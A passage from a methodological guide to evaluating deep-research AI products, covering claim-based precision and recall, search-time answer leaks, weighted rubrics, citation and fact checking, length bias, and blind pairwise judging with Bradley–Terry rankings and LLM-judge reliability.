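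Many of the 100 tasks are inverted versions of existing ones. In a reading test, a model might be given a paper and have to report the properties of a material described in it. In the inverted version, the model is given the properties and has to identify the material and the paper, which requires a search. More tasks can be added as new papers are published.

Without optional weights, the formula for precision is

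$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,p_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of claims the agent makes, $s_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $p_i$ is the share of its subclaims that are right. Recall works similarly but divides by the number of claims in the key. A wrong claim scores zero regardless of its support. A right claim also scores zero if all its subclaims are wrong, which prevents an agent from getting credit for an answer it has memorised but can't support.

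For the Halvern task, the claim would be the revenue in euros, and the subclaims could be the adjusted revenue of $450 million, the exchange rate of $1.08 and the footnote. A memo with €416.7 million and all three subclaims would score 1. A memo that reached €414.4 million by subtracting too late would not include the $450 million, so it would score two-thirds even with the loose tolerance. A memo with the right figure but no correct support would score zero.

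The team entered the tasks by hand into three products' chat windows. It asked for structured output, but Gemini still wrote ordinary reports, so the team extracted their claims by hand. GPT-4o compared the claims with the answer key. The team also checked every claim itself, added correct ones that were missing from the key, and found that its grades closely matched GPT-4o's. The last two columns give F1 for the 17 materials tasks, first for the material's name alone and then for the name and paper together.

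| Product (2025) | Precision, all tasks | Recall, all tasks | F1, all tasks | Material alone | Material and paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

In the materials columns, Perplexity and Gemini look equally good at naming materials, but Gemini almost never named both the material and the right paper. Answer-only scoring can miss this difference. A chemist who wanted to check the source would have found Perplexity considerably more useful, although neither did well.

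The conference slides for *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) also report that OpenAI's product covered 66% of the queries necessary for the tasks, Perplexity's 52% and Gemini's 47%. This is consistent with the low recall of all three. But DeepResearcher, an open agent, covered 53% with only about ten queries, so running more queries doesn't guarantee covering more of the necessary ones.

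Claim-based scoring needs a more detailed answer key and suits tasks that break down into separate facts. An evaluator can use it to check whether a due-diligence report lists the right lawsuits and cites the right court papers, but not whether the report's advice is good.

### Three kinds of search-time contamination

A well-supported answer can still come from a page that gives away the solution. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, published in June 2026, distinguishes three kinds of leak and uses a different method to detect each.

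| Kind of leak | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to the test, such as a dataset page with its name | Software matches the addresses against known dataset hosts, exam sites and benchmark names |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | Software finds the longest stretch of text shared with the question and divides its length by the question's |
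| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and the correct answer | An LLM judge reads the page, and must find the question's exact wording paired with the answer |

The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, does not count similar questions with different details, such as another patient's age, as leaks. It also does not count textbook pages from which an agent could work out the answer, since finding those is legitimate research. On a human-labelled sample, it caught 83% of answer leaks and had no false positives, so it probably undercounts leaks slightly.

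The researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical and scientific questions. After an answer leaked, its accuracy rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA, the exam in the previous section, and from 19% to 79% on a second exam, MedMCQA, over 769 leaks. The other kinds of leak had no such consistent effect. On MedQA, Tongyi did worse on questions where suspicious addresses turned up (88.0%) than on the rest (92.8%), perhaps because it searched longer when a question was hard. A suspicious address is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show that the agent benefited.

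These methods need more information than closed products provide, so the researchers checked by hand whether the pages the product had visited for each question contained the answer. The table shows the earlier result for Gemini on 100 MedQA questions alongside the results for two other products.

| Product | Visited a page with question and answer | Accuracy with search | Accuracy without search |
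|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| Valyu Deep Research | 0% | 87% | Not tested |

Valyu's clean result probably reflects its greater reliance on curated sources, such as the PubMed database of medical papers. On 100 questions taken from PubMed itself, however, most of the answers leaked (the paper gives both 65% and 78%). A clean result on one test therefore doesn't show that a product will avoid leaks on another.

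### Why many leaks can mean little inflation

A leak raises the score only if the agent would otherwise have got the question wrong. Roughly,

$$\text{inflation}=\text{leak rate}\times(\text{accuracy after a leak}-\text{accuracy without it}).$$

Gemini got 97% without search, so even if every leak led to a correct answer, leaks could inflate the score by at most about 60% × 3%, or 1.8 points. This assumes that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others. On a harder test, where an agent would get only 30% right without leaks, a 20% leak rate could add 14 points.

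Tongyi's results on MedMCQA lie between those extremes. Search raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%. Answers leaked on 24% of the questions, and it got about 95% of those right. Without the leaks, its accuracy on those questions might have been 85%, as it was on the other questions with search, or only 72.5%, as it was overall without search. The formula then gives an inflation of two to five points, so most of the 15-point gain would still come from legitimate searching.

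The researchers say contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 hard biology and chemistry questions. This seems to be the gap between Tongyi's 24.8% on all the questions and its 20.8% on those without suspicious web addresses. But answers leaked on only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two percentage points. The rest could be due to differences in difficulty or to chance.

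### Defences for a closed product

An unpublished task is still the best defence against copied answers. Before the first run, the evaluator should search for the answer and for distinctive phrases from the request. The Halvern task is safe only as long as nobody publishes its files and key. If the evaluator must use a published question, changing its details helps, because a product that copies the old answer will then be recognisably wrong.

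After each run, the evaluator should search the pages the product visited, if it shows them, for the task's wording. If any product visited a page with the solution, the evaluator can report every product's score with and without that task. If a product lists only the pages it cites, the evaluator can't rule out that it found the solution on a page it didn't cite.

The run without tools suggested earlier is also useful here. If a product answers correctly without search, the task doesn't require research, at least for that model, and a leak would have made little difference. If it fails without search but succeeds after opening a page with the solution, its success is no evidence that it can do the work. For research modes that don't work without the web, the nearest substitute is the company's ordinary chatbot with search off, ideally on the same model.

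## Scoring long reports with rubrics and citation checks

Evaluators use a rubric to grade what a long report contains, and a citation check to test whether the cited pages support it. They can't use a single answer key to grade a report on whether a company should enter a foreign market, because two good reports could reach different conclusions, and a report could get every figure right without making a recommendation.

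### Turning a task into criteria

In an invented task, a heat-pump manufacturer asks whether to start selling in a particular country. The expert who writes the rubric first lists the explicit requirements, which are the things the request asks for, such as the current household grant and a recommendation. The expert then adds implicit requirements, which a well-informed reader would expect without asking. For example, if the grant scheme closes in December, a useful report has to mention it.

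Each criterion should be atomic, meaning it checks only one thing. "Gives the grant and its closing date" isn't atomic, because a grader can't clearly pass or fail a report that gives only the grant.

A criterion should also contain the expected answer. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report on why small cities lose workers. The criterion "gave reasons for labor loss" would accept any reason, including one the agent made up. The paper's version requires the report to attribute the loss to a mismatch in the structure of jobs, which a judge can check without knowing the subject.

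How closely an LLM judge agrees with people also depends on how the criteria are worded. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that including short examples in a criterion improved agreement slightly, while letting a language model elaborate on the criteria made it much worse.

Other people then review the draft. Sharma and colleagues used three people per task. The first wrote the request and rubric, the second sent comments until both were satisfied, and the third reviewed the result independently. These people had strong technical backgrounds and chose familiar subjects, but were not specialists in each one. The 101 tasks took more than 2,800 hours in total, or about 28 hours each.

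*DRACO* (2026), Perplexity's benchmark, drew on 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. One specialist drafted each rubric with a language model's help, usually in under an hour, and a second revised it. The team then tried the task on Perplexity's own product. If the product scored above 90%, the task was too easy or the rubric too lenient, and the first specialist had to revise it. This happened to about 45% of the tasks. Final reviewers sent back about another 10% of the rubrics.

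This is another reason to do trial runs on a product outside the comparison. Otherwise the final rubric depends partly on one competitor's mistakes.

### Weights and penalties

Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a mandatory criterion, without which the report is fundamentally flawed. A weight of −4 or −5 marks an error serious enough to invalidate the report or make it harmful. Smaller weights are for optional qualities and lesser faults. A rubric for the heat-pump task might look like this:

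| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the current household grant | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends for or against entering the market | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions that the scheme closes in December | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Puts the recommendation on the first page | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cites a fabricated source | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | 13 positive points | 6 | 8 |

The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights:

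$$S_A=\frac{5+3+2-4}{13}\approx 46\%,\qquad S_B=\frac{3+3+2}{13}\approx 62\%$$

Without the penalty, A would lead with 10/13, or 77%. With a penalty of 2 instead of 4, the reports would tie. The winner therefore depends on how many points the expert deducts for a fabricated source.

B also scores higher even though it omits the grant, the most important fact in the rubric. Both reports have a fundamental flaw on Sharma and colleagues' scale, so a manager who only wants to know whether either product is good enough should reject both, regardless of their percentage scores.

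Sharma and colleagues also give half credit for a partly met criterion. If B had given last year's grant and the judge had counted that as half right, B would have scored 10.5/13, or 81%. Half credit raised the scores of all three products they tested by six to eight points but didn't change their ranking.

*DRACO* uses a much wider range of weights. Penalties outside medicine are typically between 10 and 25 points, but the penalty for a dangerous medical recommendation can be 500. The final score can't fall below zero. *DRACO* also reports an unweighted pass rate, in which avoiding a fault counts the same as meeting a positive criterion. In the heat-pump example, A would pass three of the five criteria and B four. A dangerous recommendation could reduce a report's weighted score to zero but would lower its pass rate by only about 2.5 percentage points, since each task has about 40 criteria.

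The seven systems in *DRACO* rank in the same order on both measures, so differences in weighting seem to matter little over 100 tasks. They can decide the result on a single shared task, so both figures are worth publishing.

### Where published benchmarks get their criteria

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, leave the criteria to a language model. (Despite the name, this is not FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench.) Specialists wrote the 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The scoring method, called RACE, works like this:

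1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides how much comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability should count for the task.
2. It writes weighted criteria under each of these headings.
3. It reads the product's report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
4. The final score is the product's share of the points that the two reports earned together:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{report}}{\text{report}+\text{reference}}$$

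A report that earns as many points as the reference scores 50%, one with two-thirds as many scores 40%, and one with twice as many scores 67%. Small differences in score can therefore represent fairly large differences in points. Grok's DeeperSearch scored 40.2%, so it earned only about two-thirds of the reference's points.

Du and colleagues added reference reports because the judge tended to give every report a high score when it read them one at a time. These came from the April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research. A Gemini model wrote the criteria and graded the newer Gemini reports against them. Sharma and colleagues criticise this kind of circularity, but Gemini also finished slightly ahead of OpenAI on their own human-written rubrics, so the circularity may not have decided the order.

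The judge model can also become unavailable. According to an April 2026 notice in the *DeepResearch Bench* code repository, Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, and the team was comparing possible replacements. Scores from a new judge may not be comparable with the old ones.

*DeepResearch Bench II* takes its criteria from expert articles. Li, Du and colleagues found 132 open-access reviews and reports on similar subjects and turned each into a task. A language model extracted criteria from each article, then checked the article against them. If the article met fewer than 90% of the criteria for information or analysis, the model had probably invented some, so it started again. People then removed unclear or redundant criteria, and specialists spent more than 400 hours refining the rest. The final set has 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task.

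*DRACO* started with 1,000 difficult requests from users who were dissatisfied with the answers from Perplexity's product. Software removed personal information and added missing details, such as the reader's job, the period to cover and the format of the report. The team then narrowed these requests to 100 tasks.

The table shows the results, in percent, that each benchmark's original paper reported for the products. The rows use different scales and product versions, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

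| Benchmark | Source of criteria | Criteria per task | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (2025) | Language model | About 25 | 47.0 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| ResearchRubrics (2025) | Three reviewers | 26 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 56.6 | Not tested |
| DeepResearch Bench II (late 2025) | Expert articles | 71 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| DRACO (early 2026) | Specialists with a language model | 39 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 70.5 | Not tested |

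Newer systems have scored higher than some of these results. No product exceeded 68% on ResearchRubrics in 2025, but Meituan has since reported 79.8% for its own agent. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses a slightly smaller set of 130 tasks, is 56.1%.

The same model can have two scores on one benchmark. Li, Du and colleagues report 44.6% for Gemini Deep Research running on Gemini 3 Pro, while Meituan cited a leaderboard figure of 41.4%.

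### What the totals hide

In *DeepResearch Bench II*, Grok met 91% of the criteria for presentation but only 34% of those for finding the right information. OpenAI's product, which came first overall, met 89% and 40%. In *DRACO*, Perplexity's best version similarly scored 90.3% on presentation and 67.9% on factual accuracy. Someone skimming these reports would mostly see the presentation, which the products already do well. A rubric that gave presentation half the weight would make the products look more alike than they are.

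In the ResearchRubrics results, 45% to 50% of all failures involved implicit requirements or synthesis, which means combining evidence from several sources into one argument. Most of the failed implicit criteria were optional. The products usually covered the essentials that the request left unstated, but missed finer points that a good analyst would have included.

A single total also can't show whether a report covers many topics briefly or a few in detail. Huang and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same for depth on DRBench Pro (53.7% and 54.0%), but Grok scored higher for breadth (49.1% versus 43.1%). A manager surveying a new market might prefer Grok, although the two would be about equally useful for following up one topic.

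*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) shows that a system's ranking can change a lot with the type of rubric. The team rewrote the DeepResearch Bench tasks with more detailed instructions, added three to five checklist items to each, and scored 13 systems with both RACE and the checklists. Tongyi DeepResearch came last on RACE, with 30.1%, but second on the checklists, with 67.5%. Gemini came first on RACE but met only 63.0% of the checklist items.

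A report can include all four items on a checklist and still be much less detailed than the reference report. The checklist is probably a better guide than comparison with the reference for a regulatory filing, where an omitted item may cause a rejection. But it could miss most of what the reader of a strategy paper cares about.

### Checking citations step by step

Meeting a criterion doesn't establish that a report's sources are sound. Suppose the heat-pump report contains the sentence "The grant is €5,000 and the scheme closes in December", with a link to a government page. The evaluator checks it as follows:

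1. Split the text into separate factual claims and pair each with its link. This sentence contains two claims, the amount and the closing date.
2. Merge duplicates. If the report repeats the €5,000 figure in its summary with the same link, it counts once.
3. Open the cited page and save the text.
4. Decide whether the page supports each claim. If it gives the amount but no closing date, the first claim passes and the second fails.
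5. Count the claims without a link separately.

Step 4 needs a written rule for how much support is enough. Du and colleagues require the page to provide sufficient evidence for the claim. Under the judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, a cited passage counts as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. A judge who applies this looser rule to a whole sentence could pass the link even if half the sentence is unsupported.

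Step 5 needs one too, because not every sentence requires a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* requires a citation for a concrete fact, number, comparison or attribution, but not for an introduction, a transition or a summary of claims that already have citations.

Du and colleagues automated most of these steps in a method called FACT, which produces two figures. Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that the linked page supports, and effective citations is the number of supported claims per report.

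| Product (2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Neither citation accuracy nor the number of supported citations is enough alone. Grok's accuracy was slightly higher than Gemini's, but its reports had far fewer sources to follow up. Gemini's figures imply roughly 25 unsupported citations per report, against three or four for Perplexity. A reader who needs a few reliable facts might prefer Perplexity, while someone collecting leads might accept Gemini's errors to get over three times as many supported claims.

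OPPO's team applied the same two measures to its rewritten tasks and found much lower accuracy, 57.1% for Gemini and 5.3% for Perplexity. The team suggests that the more demanding requests caused the drop. But it also reports 29.3 effective citations for Perplexity, which at 5.3% accuracy would require more than 550 cited claims in each report. One of the figures may be wrong, or the two may be based on different counts, so Perplexity's result needs to be checked against the underlying reports before it is used.

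### Accurate citations alongside uncited text

A report with one perfect citation and 99 uncited claims has a citation accuracy of 100%. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ResearcherBench*, therefore use two measures:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{cited claims}},\qquad \text{groundedness}=\frac{\text{cited claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

In March and April 2025, products were tested on 65 open questions in AI research. The last column shows the two measures multiplied together, which is roughly the share of all claims that had a supporting citation.

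| Product (2025 results) | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Claims with a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.86 | 0.59 | About 51% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.85 | 0.56 | About 48% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.84 | 0.34 | About 29% |
| Grok 3 DeeperSearch | 0.80 | 0.31 | About 25% |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.69 | 0.32 | About 22% |

OpenAI's citations were about as accurate as Gemini's, but two-thirds of the claims in its reports had no citation. An evaluator who checked only the links would have missed this difference.

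Uncited claims aren't necessarily false. OpenAI's product also had the highest rubric score, at 70%, just ahead of Gemini's 69%. Xu and colleagues suggest that good answers to open research questions depend on reasoning that no single source contains. This is plausible for a question about the future of AI models, but less convincing for an uncited market figure, whose source someone at the company would have to find.

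A claim can be false even when its citation supports it, because the cited page may be wrong. Li, Du and colleagues make this objection to several benchmarks, including the original DeepResearch Bench. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to its citation, the passage in the source and the source's reliability. An evaluator with one task can check all of this by hand for the few figures that the recommendation depends on.

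### Checking claims that have no citation

In DeepResearchEval, Wang and colleagues checked facts without depending on the reports' citations. An agent built on GPT-5 mini picked out the checkable statements in each report, such as those with names, dates or numbers. It then searched the web for evidence, whether or not the report gave a source, and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each report's quality separately, using four general headings and up to three that it created for the task. For a comparison of policies in several countries, for instance, it added a heading for how useful the chosen measures were.

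Quality is out of ten. The last four columns are averages per report.

| Product (2025) | Quality | Statements right | Statements checked | Wrong | Unknown | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.51 | 76.6% | 87.0 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 51,800 |
| Claude | 7.53 | 60.7% | 57.3 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 26,300 |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 76.2% | 46.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 41,300 |
| Qwen | 7.17 | 72.4% | 37.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 29,800 |
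| Doubao | 7.06 | 69.5% | 80.8 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 48,400 |
| Grok | 6.92 | 61.8% | 47.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 11,000 |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 58.9% | 61.3 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 13,700 |
| Manus | 5.95 | 82.3% | 57.9 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 30,800 |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 76.4% | 25.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5,500 |

Manus came second from last for quality but had the largest share of correct statements. Grok scored almost a point higher on quality but made more than twice as many wrong statements per report. The two rankings can differ this way because Wang and colleagues told the quality judge to leave factual accuracy out of the headings it created. A buyer who looked only at the quality scores would have chosen Grok over Manus without seeing that it made more errors.

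The percentages count unknown statements as failures. Excluding those statements raises Grok's share to 84% and Manus's to 96%. Much of Grok's low figure comes from statements the agent couldn't confirm, rather than ones it found to be false.

Fact-checkers make mistakes, so it helps to have a way of correcting them. In *DeepFact*, if a checking program's verdict differs from a recorded label, the program has to submit its evidence. An auditor then decides which is right, and any correction to the label takes effect before scoring. An evaluator could use the same procedure when an LLM judge and a colleague reach different verdicts on a claim.

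Fact-checking can't detect omissions, as Huang and colleagues point out, so only a rubric can penalise a report for what it leaves out. A heat-pump report could consist of three true, well-sourced sentences and never mention that the grant is about to end. DeepSeek's short reports had the fewest wrong statements of the nine products and the lowest quality score.

### Rewards for length

A longer report has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Gemini and OpenAI, so length accounts for at most 8% of the variation in scores. They couldn't tell whether the longer reports contained more useful information or the judges favoured length.

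Across the nine products in DeepResearchEval, the correlation between average length and quality is about 0.66, based on the published figures. But it falls to about 0.12 without Gemini and DeepSeek, the longest and shortest. Claude outscored OpenAI with much shorter reports, and Grok outscored Manus with reports about a third as long. *DRACO* also found no simple reward for length. Perplexity's best version produced about 8,800 tokens of output per task, while OpenAI's o3 product produced almost 25,000 and scored 18 points lower. (These counts may include text that isn't in the report.)

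To check whether a judge using the rubric rewards length, an evaluator can pad a finished report with repetition and general remarks, then see whether its score rises. A page limit in the request and a small penalty for irrelevant material also help. Without either, an agent that lists every possible risk may earn the points for the one that matters, while leaving the reader to work out which it is.

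### Good reports that the rubric doesn't expect

Specific criteria make it harder for an invented explanation to pass, but a good one can also fail them. If a report attributes the loss of workers in small cities to housing costs and supports this with newer data, it still fails the criterion about the structure of jobs. The self-check in *DeepResearch Bench II* ensures that the original article would score well, but an equally good article by someone else might not.

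*RubricAtlas* (2026) reduces this problem by drawing its criteria from several expert reports on the same type of subject, so that one author's choices matter less. These criteria measure only whether a report includes the expected analyses. The paper's general-purpose tests of whether the arguments are valid still need more validation.

For a single task, two experts can each outline an answer independently. Points in both outlines are good candidates for mandatory criteria. If only one expert includes a point, it should probably be optional, or the criterion should accept alternatives. For example, "recommends entering the market" could become "makes a recommendation that follows from the grant, the closing date and the expected sales".

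Some reports will still make good points that the rubric didn't anticipate. The evaluator can copy these points out, remove the product names and ask the experts whether each deserves credit. Any criterion the experts add has to apply to every report.

### Paywalled and vanished sources

Citation checks also depend on whether the checker can open the cited page. Suppose a report has 20 cited claims, of which 15 are supported, one is unsupported, and four cite paywalled pages the checker can't open. Its citation accuracy is 75% if the evaluator counts those four as failures and 94% if the evaluator leaves them out. FACT has only two verdicts, "support" and "not support", and neither fits a claim that couldn't be checked. Adding a third verdict, "couldn't check", solves this if the evaluator also publishes how many claims received it.

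Counting pages that an automated checker can't open as failures is particularly unfair to a product with access to paid databases, because those pages may be its best sources. But leaving them all out of the score would let an agent cite, without penalty, pages that nobody can open. A person with a subscription can check the most important paywalled pages.

A broken link is harder to judge, because the agent may have invented the page or the owner may have removed it. A copy saved on the day of the run usually shows whether the page existed. Without one, the evaluator should search for the title and check a web archive before calling the source fabricated. If Report A's missing source turns out to be a real government page that has since disappeared, the penalty no longer applies, and A beats B with a score of 77% instead of 46%.

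## Blind side-by-side judging and the reliability of graders

In a pairwise comparison, graders can reward a good point that a rubric's writer didn't anticipate. But both people and LLM judges may also favour a familiar brand, a longer report or whichever report they read first.

### How to run a blind comparison

Blinding means hiding which product wrote which report. One way to do it is as follows:

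1. A colleague who won't be grading copies each report and removes product names, logos and stock phrases. Links need checking too, because tracking codes in a web address can contain a product's name.
2. The colleague puts every copy into the same font, heading style and citation style, without changing the words, tables or charts.
3. Each copy gets a random code. The order within each pair is also random, with each product coming first about half the time.
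4. Graders from the profession that would use the report receive the original request and both reports.
5. They read both before choosing the first, the second or a tie.
6. They give a one-sentence reason and a confidence level of low, medium or high.
7. At the end, they guess which product wrote each report. If they are right much more often than chance, the blinding failed.

A grader who prefers a report because "the tables are clearer" may not have noticed a wrong figure. If one product wins seven comparisons out of ten but nearly always with low confidence, the two products are probably close. The evaluator shouldn't drop low-confidence verdicts after seeing which product they help.

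Allowing ties matters for LLM judges as well as people. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judge models often pick a winner even when the scores they give the two outputs separately are close. Without a tie option, that pick counts as a full win.

Standardising the format can introduce its own bias. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts compare reports from six systems that answer scientific questions, all presented in one format. The experts ranked Elicit fifth, while the automated benchmark they were testing ranked it second. Hwang and colleagues suggest that their reformatting may partly explain the difference. When comparing agents as deployed, the evaluator can show graders the original layouts after the blind round and record any changed verdicts separately.

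### From verdicts to a ranking

If every product meets every other equally often, its share of wins is a fair measure. Otherwise, a product might have a high share because it mostly faced weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each product a strength $p$, such that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

Suppose graders compare products A and B 12 times, preferring A seven times and B three times, with two ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each, A has 8 wins and B has 4, so A is twice as strong as B. B then gets 9 wins to C's 3, so B is three times as strong as C. With C's strength set at 1, B's is 3 and A's is 6. The model predicts that A would beat C in 6/7 (86%) of comparisons, although graders never compared the two.

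Results from more products rarely fit this neatly. Software then finds the strengths for which each product's expected number of wins equals its actual number $W_i$:

$$W_i=\sum_{j\ne i} n_{ij}\,\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between products $i$ and $j$.

In a small test, one product can easily win every comparison, and the model then gives it an infinite strength. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) avoids this by adding half a win in each direction for every pair. The model also assumes one consistent order. If graders prefer A to B for its figures, B to C for its advice and C to A for its brevity, the model may rate all three equal and hide the pattern. Publishing the table of wins next to the strengths keeps the pattern visible.

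A strength estimate means little unless we know who judged the comparisons. In *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team at the software company Atlassian reports that its agent beat OpenAI's deep-research product in 77.2% of comparisons and lost in 4.4%. If ties count as half wins, that result makes Atlassian's agent more than six times as strong. But the judge was an LLM that the paper doesn't name, and Atlassian chose the test.

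### CompareDR's method and ranking

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a much more informative example, though some of its authors work for Meituan, which owns LongCat. It uses 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from the original DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. Nine systems each wrote one report per task, for a total of 360.

Language models drafted criteria based on the existing rubrics. Three people reviewed them, and the team fixed the final 1,099 before grading began. Of these, 776 apply to one report, such as whether a spending estimate states its assumptions. The other 323 apply to a pair, such as which of two market analyses is more useful for the task. Wu and colleagues call their method hybrid because it uses both kinds:

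1. GPT-5.5 scores each report from 1 to 5 on the single-report criteria.
2. It maps each report's claims and reasoning, with links to the passages they come from.
3. It uses the maps to find where two reports differ, then compares them on each pairwise criterion, once in each order.
4. A DeepSeek model checks claims that could change a score or verdict, first against the cited pages and then by searching.
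5. An extension of Bradley–Terry that keeps ties and degrees of preference turns the pairwise verdicts into scores, which the team combines with the scores from step 1.

Evidence and meeting the request each count for 30% of the total score, and insight and readability each count for 20%. The table shows the totals and three of the component scores.

| System | Model | Evidence | Reasoning | Readability | Total |
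|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-6 | 86.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | LongCat | 83.6 | 82.6 | 66.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi Researcher | Kimi K3 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Research | Claude Opus 5 | 69.6 | 52.0 | 45.3 | 66.9 |
| MiniMax Agent | MiniMax M3 | 60.9 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT Researcher (open source) | GPT-5.5 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 46.3 | 59.0 |
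| DuMate Deep Research | Not disclosed | 50.2 | 35.1 | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.1 | 35.5 | 33.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.6 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 38.5 |

### How often CompareDR's judge agreed with a person

To test the method, a member of the project team compared 80 pairs of anonymised reports, two pairs per task, and chose a winner or called a tie for each pair without seeing the judge's verdicts.

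| Method | Matches out of 80 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 69 | 86.25% |
| GPT-5.5 reads both reports and picks one (direct) | 67 | 83.75% |
| Pairwise criteria only | 66 | 82.5% |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 63 | 78.75% |
| Single-report criteria only | 62 | 77.5% |
| Each source benchmark's own scoring | 51 | 63.75% |

The hybrid method beat the direct judge by only two pairs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points, so the two may be equally good. An evaluator with a small budget could reasonably start with a direct judge, because the full evaluation of nine systems used at least 688 million tokens.

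The reviewer called seven pairs ties, and the hybrid method missed all seven. It got 69 of the other 73 pairs right (95%). The method is therefore good at finding a clear winner but poor at recognising ties, which is a serious weakness when two products are close. Its agreement also varied with the quality being judged, from 78.75% for reasoning to 58.75% for evidence.

Wu and colleagues also had a coding agent revise 40 reports, producing a better, a worse and an equally good version of each. With DeepSeek as judge, the hybrid method rated 32 of the 40 better versions as better, but only 19 of the 40 worse versions as worse. It scored 26 of 39 equally good versions as ties. The team chose the threshold for a tie using these same reports, so the method might do worse on new ones.

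One person made all 80 comparisons, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The pairs also came from a separate set of reports by seven of the systems. LongCat scored 68.8 in that set, almost 14 points below its total in the main ranking, while no other system's score differed by more than 1.4 points. So the human preferences don't show that people would rate LongCat's main-ranking reports nearly as highly as ChatGPT's.

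### Order, length and polish

When Wu and colleagues swapped the order of two reports, 6.5% of GPT-5.5's verdicts on individual criteria reversed, and another 2.4% changed between a tie and a win. On a set of 20 tasks, GPT-5.5 reversed 6.3% of its verdicts, compared with 13.0% for DeepSeek and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a smaller trial, Gemini reversed 20 readability verdicts, and in every case it had picked whichever report came first.

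To correct for order bias in a judge model, the evaluator should run every pair in both orders. Han and Kim count the pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Human graders can't forget a report they have read, so the evaluator should show report A first to one grader and report B first to another.

Swapping the order of the reports does not correct for length bias. The padding test from the previous section also works here, with graders comparing the padded report to the original.

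People may be more swayed by polish than judge models are. *DSArena* (2026) compared human votes on data-science reports with the verdicts of three LLM judges. People more often chose visually richer reports, while the judges tended to favor analyses with more tool calls and generated files. Each judge matched 66% to 67% of the human votes, and the resulting rankings of agents agreed only loosely. Asking graders to judge content and presentation separately makes the influence of polish easier to see.

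### Testing whether a judge favours its own family

Gemini's product came first in DeepResearchEval, where Gemini 2.5 Pro graded quality, and ChatGPT came first in CompareDR, where GPT-5.5 was the grader. This looks like self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate output from its own model or company.

This doesn't prove self-preference, because the winners may have been better. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Surface* that the gap between a judge's scores for its own output and for others' reflects both self-preference and real differences in quality. The two winning products also date from different years, and CompareDR's Gemini ran on a Flash model.

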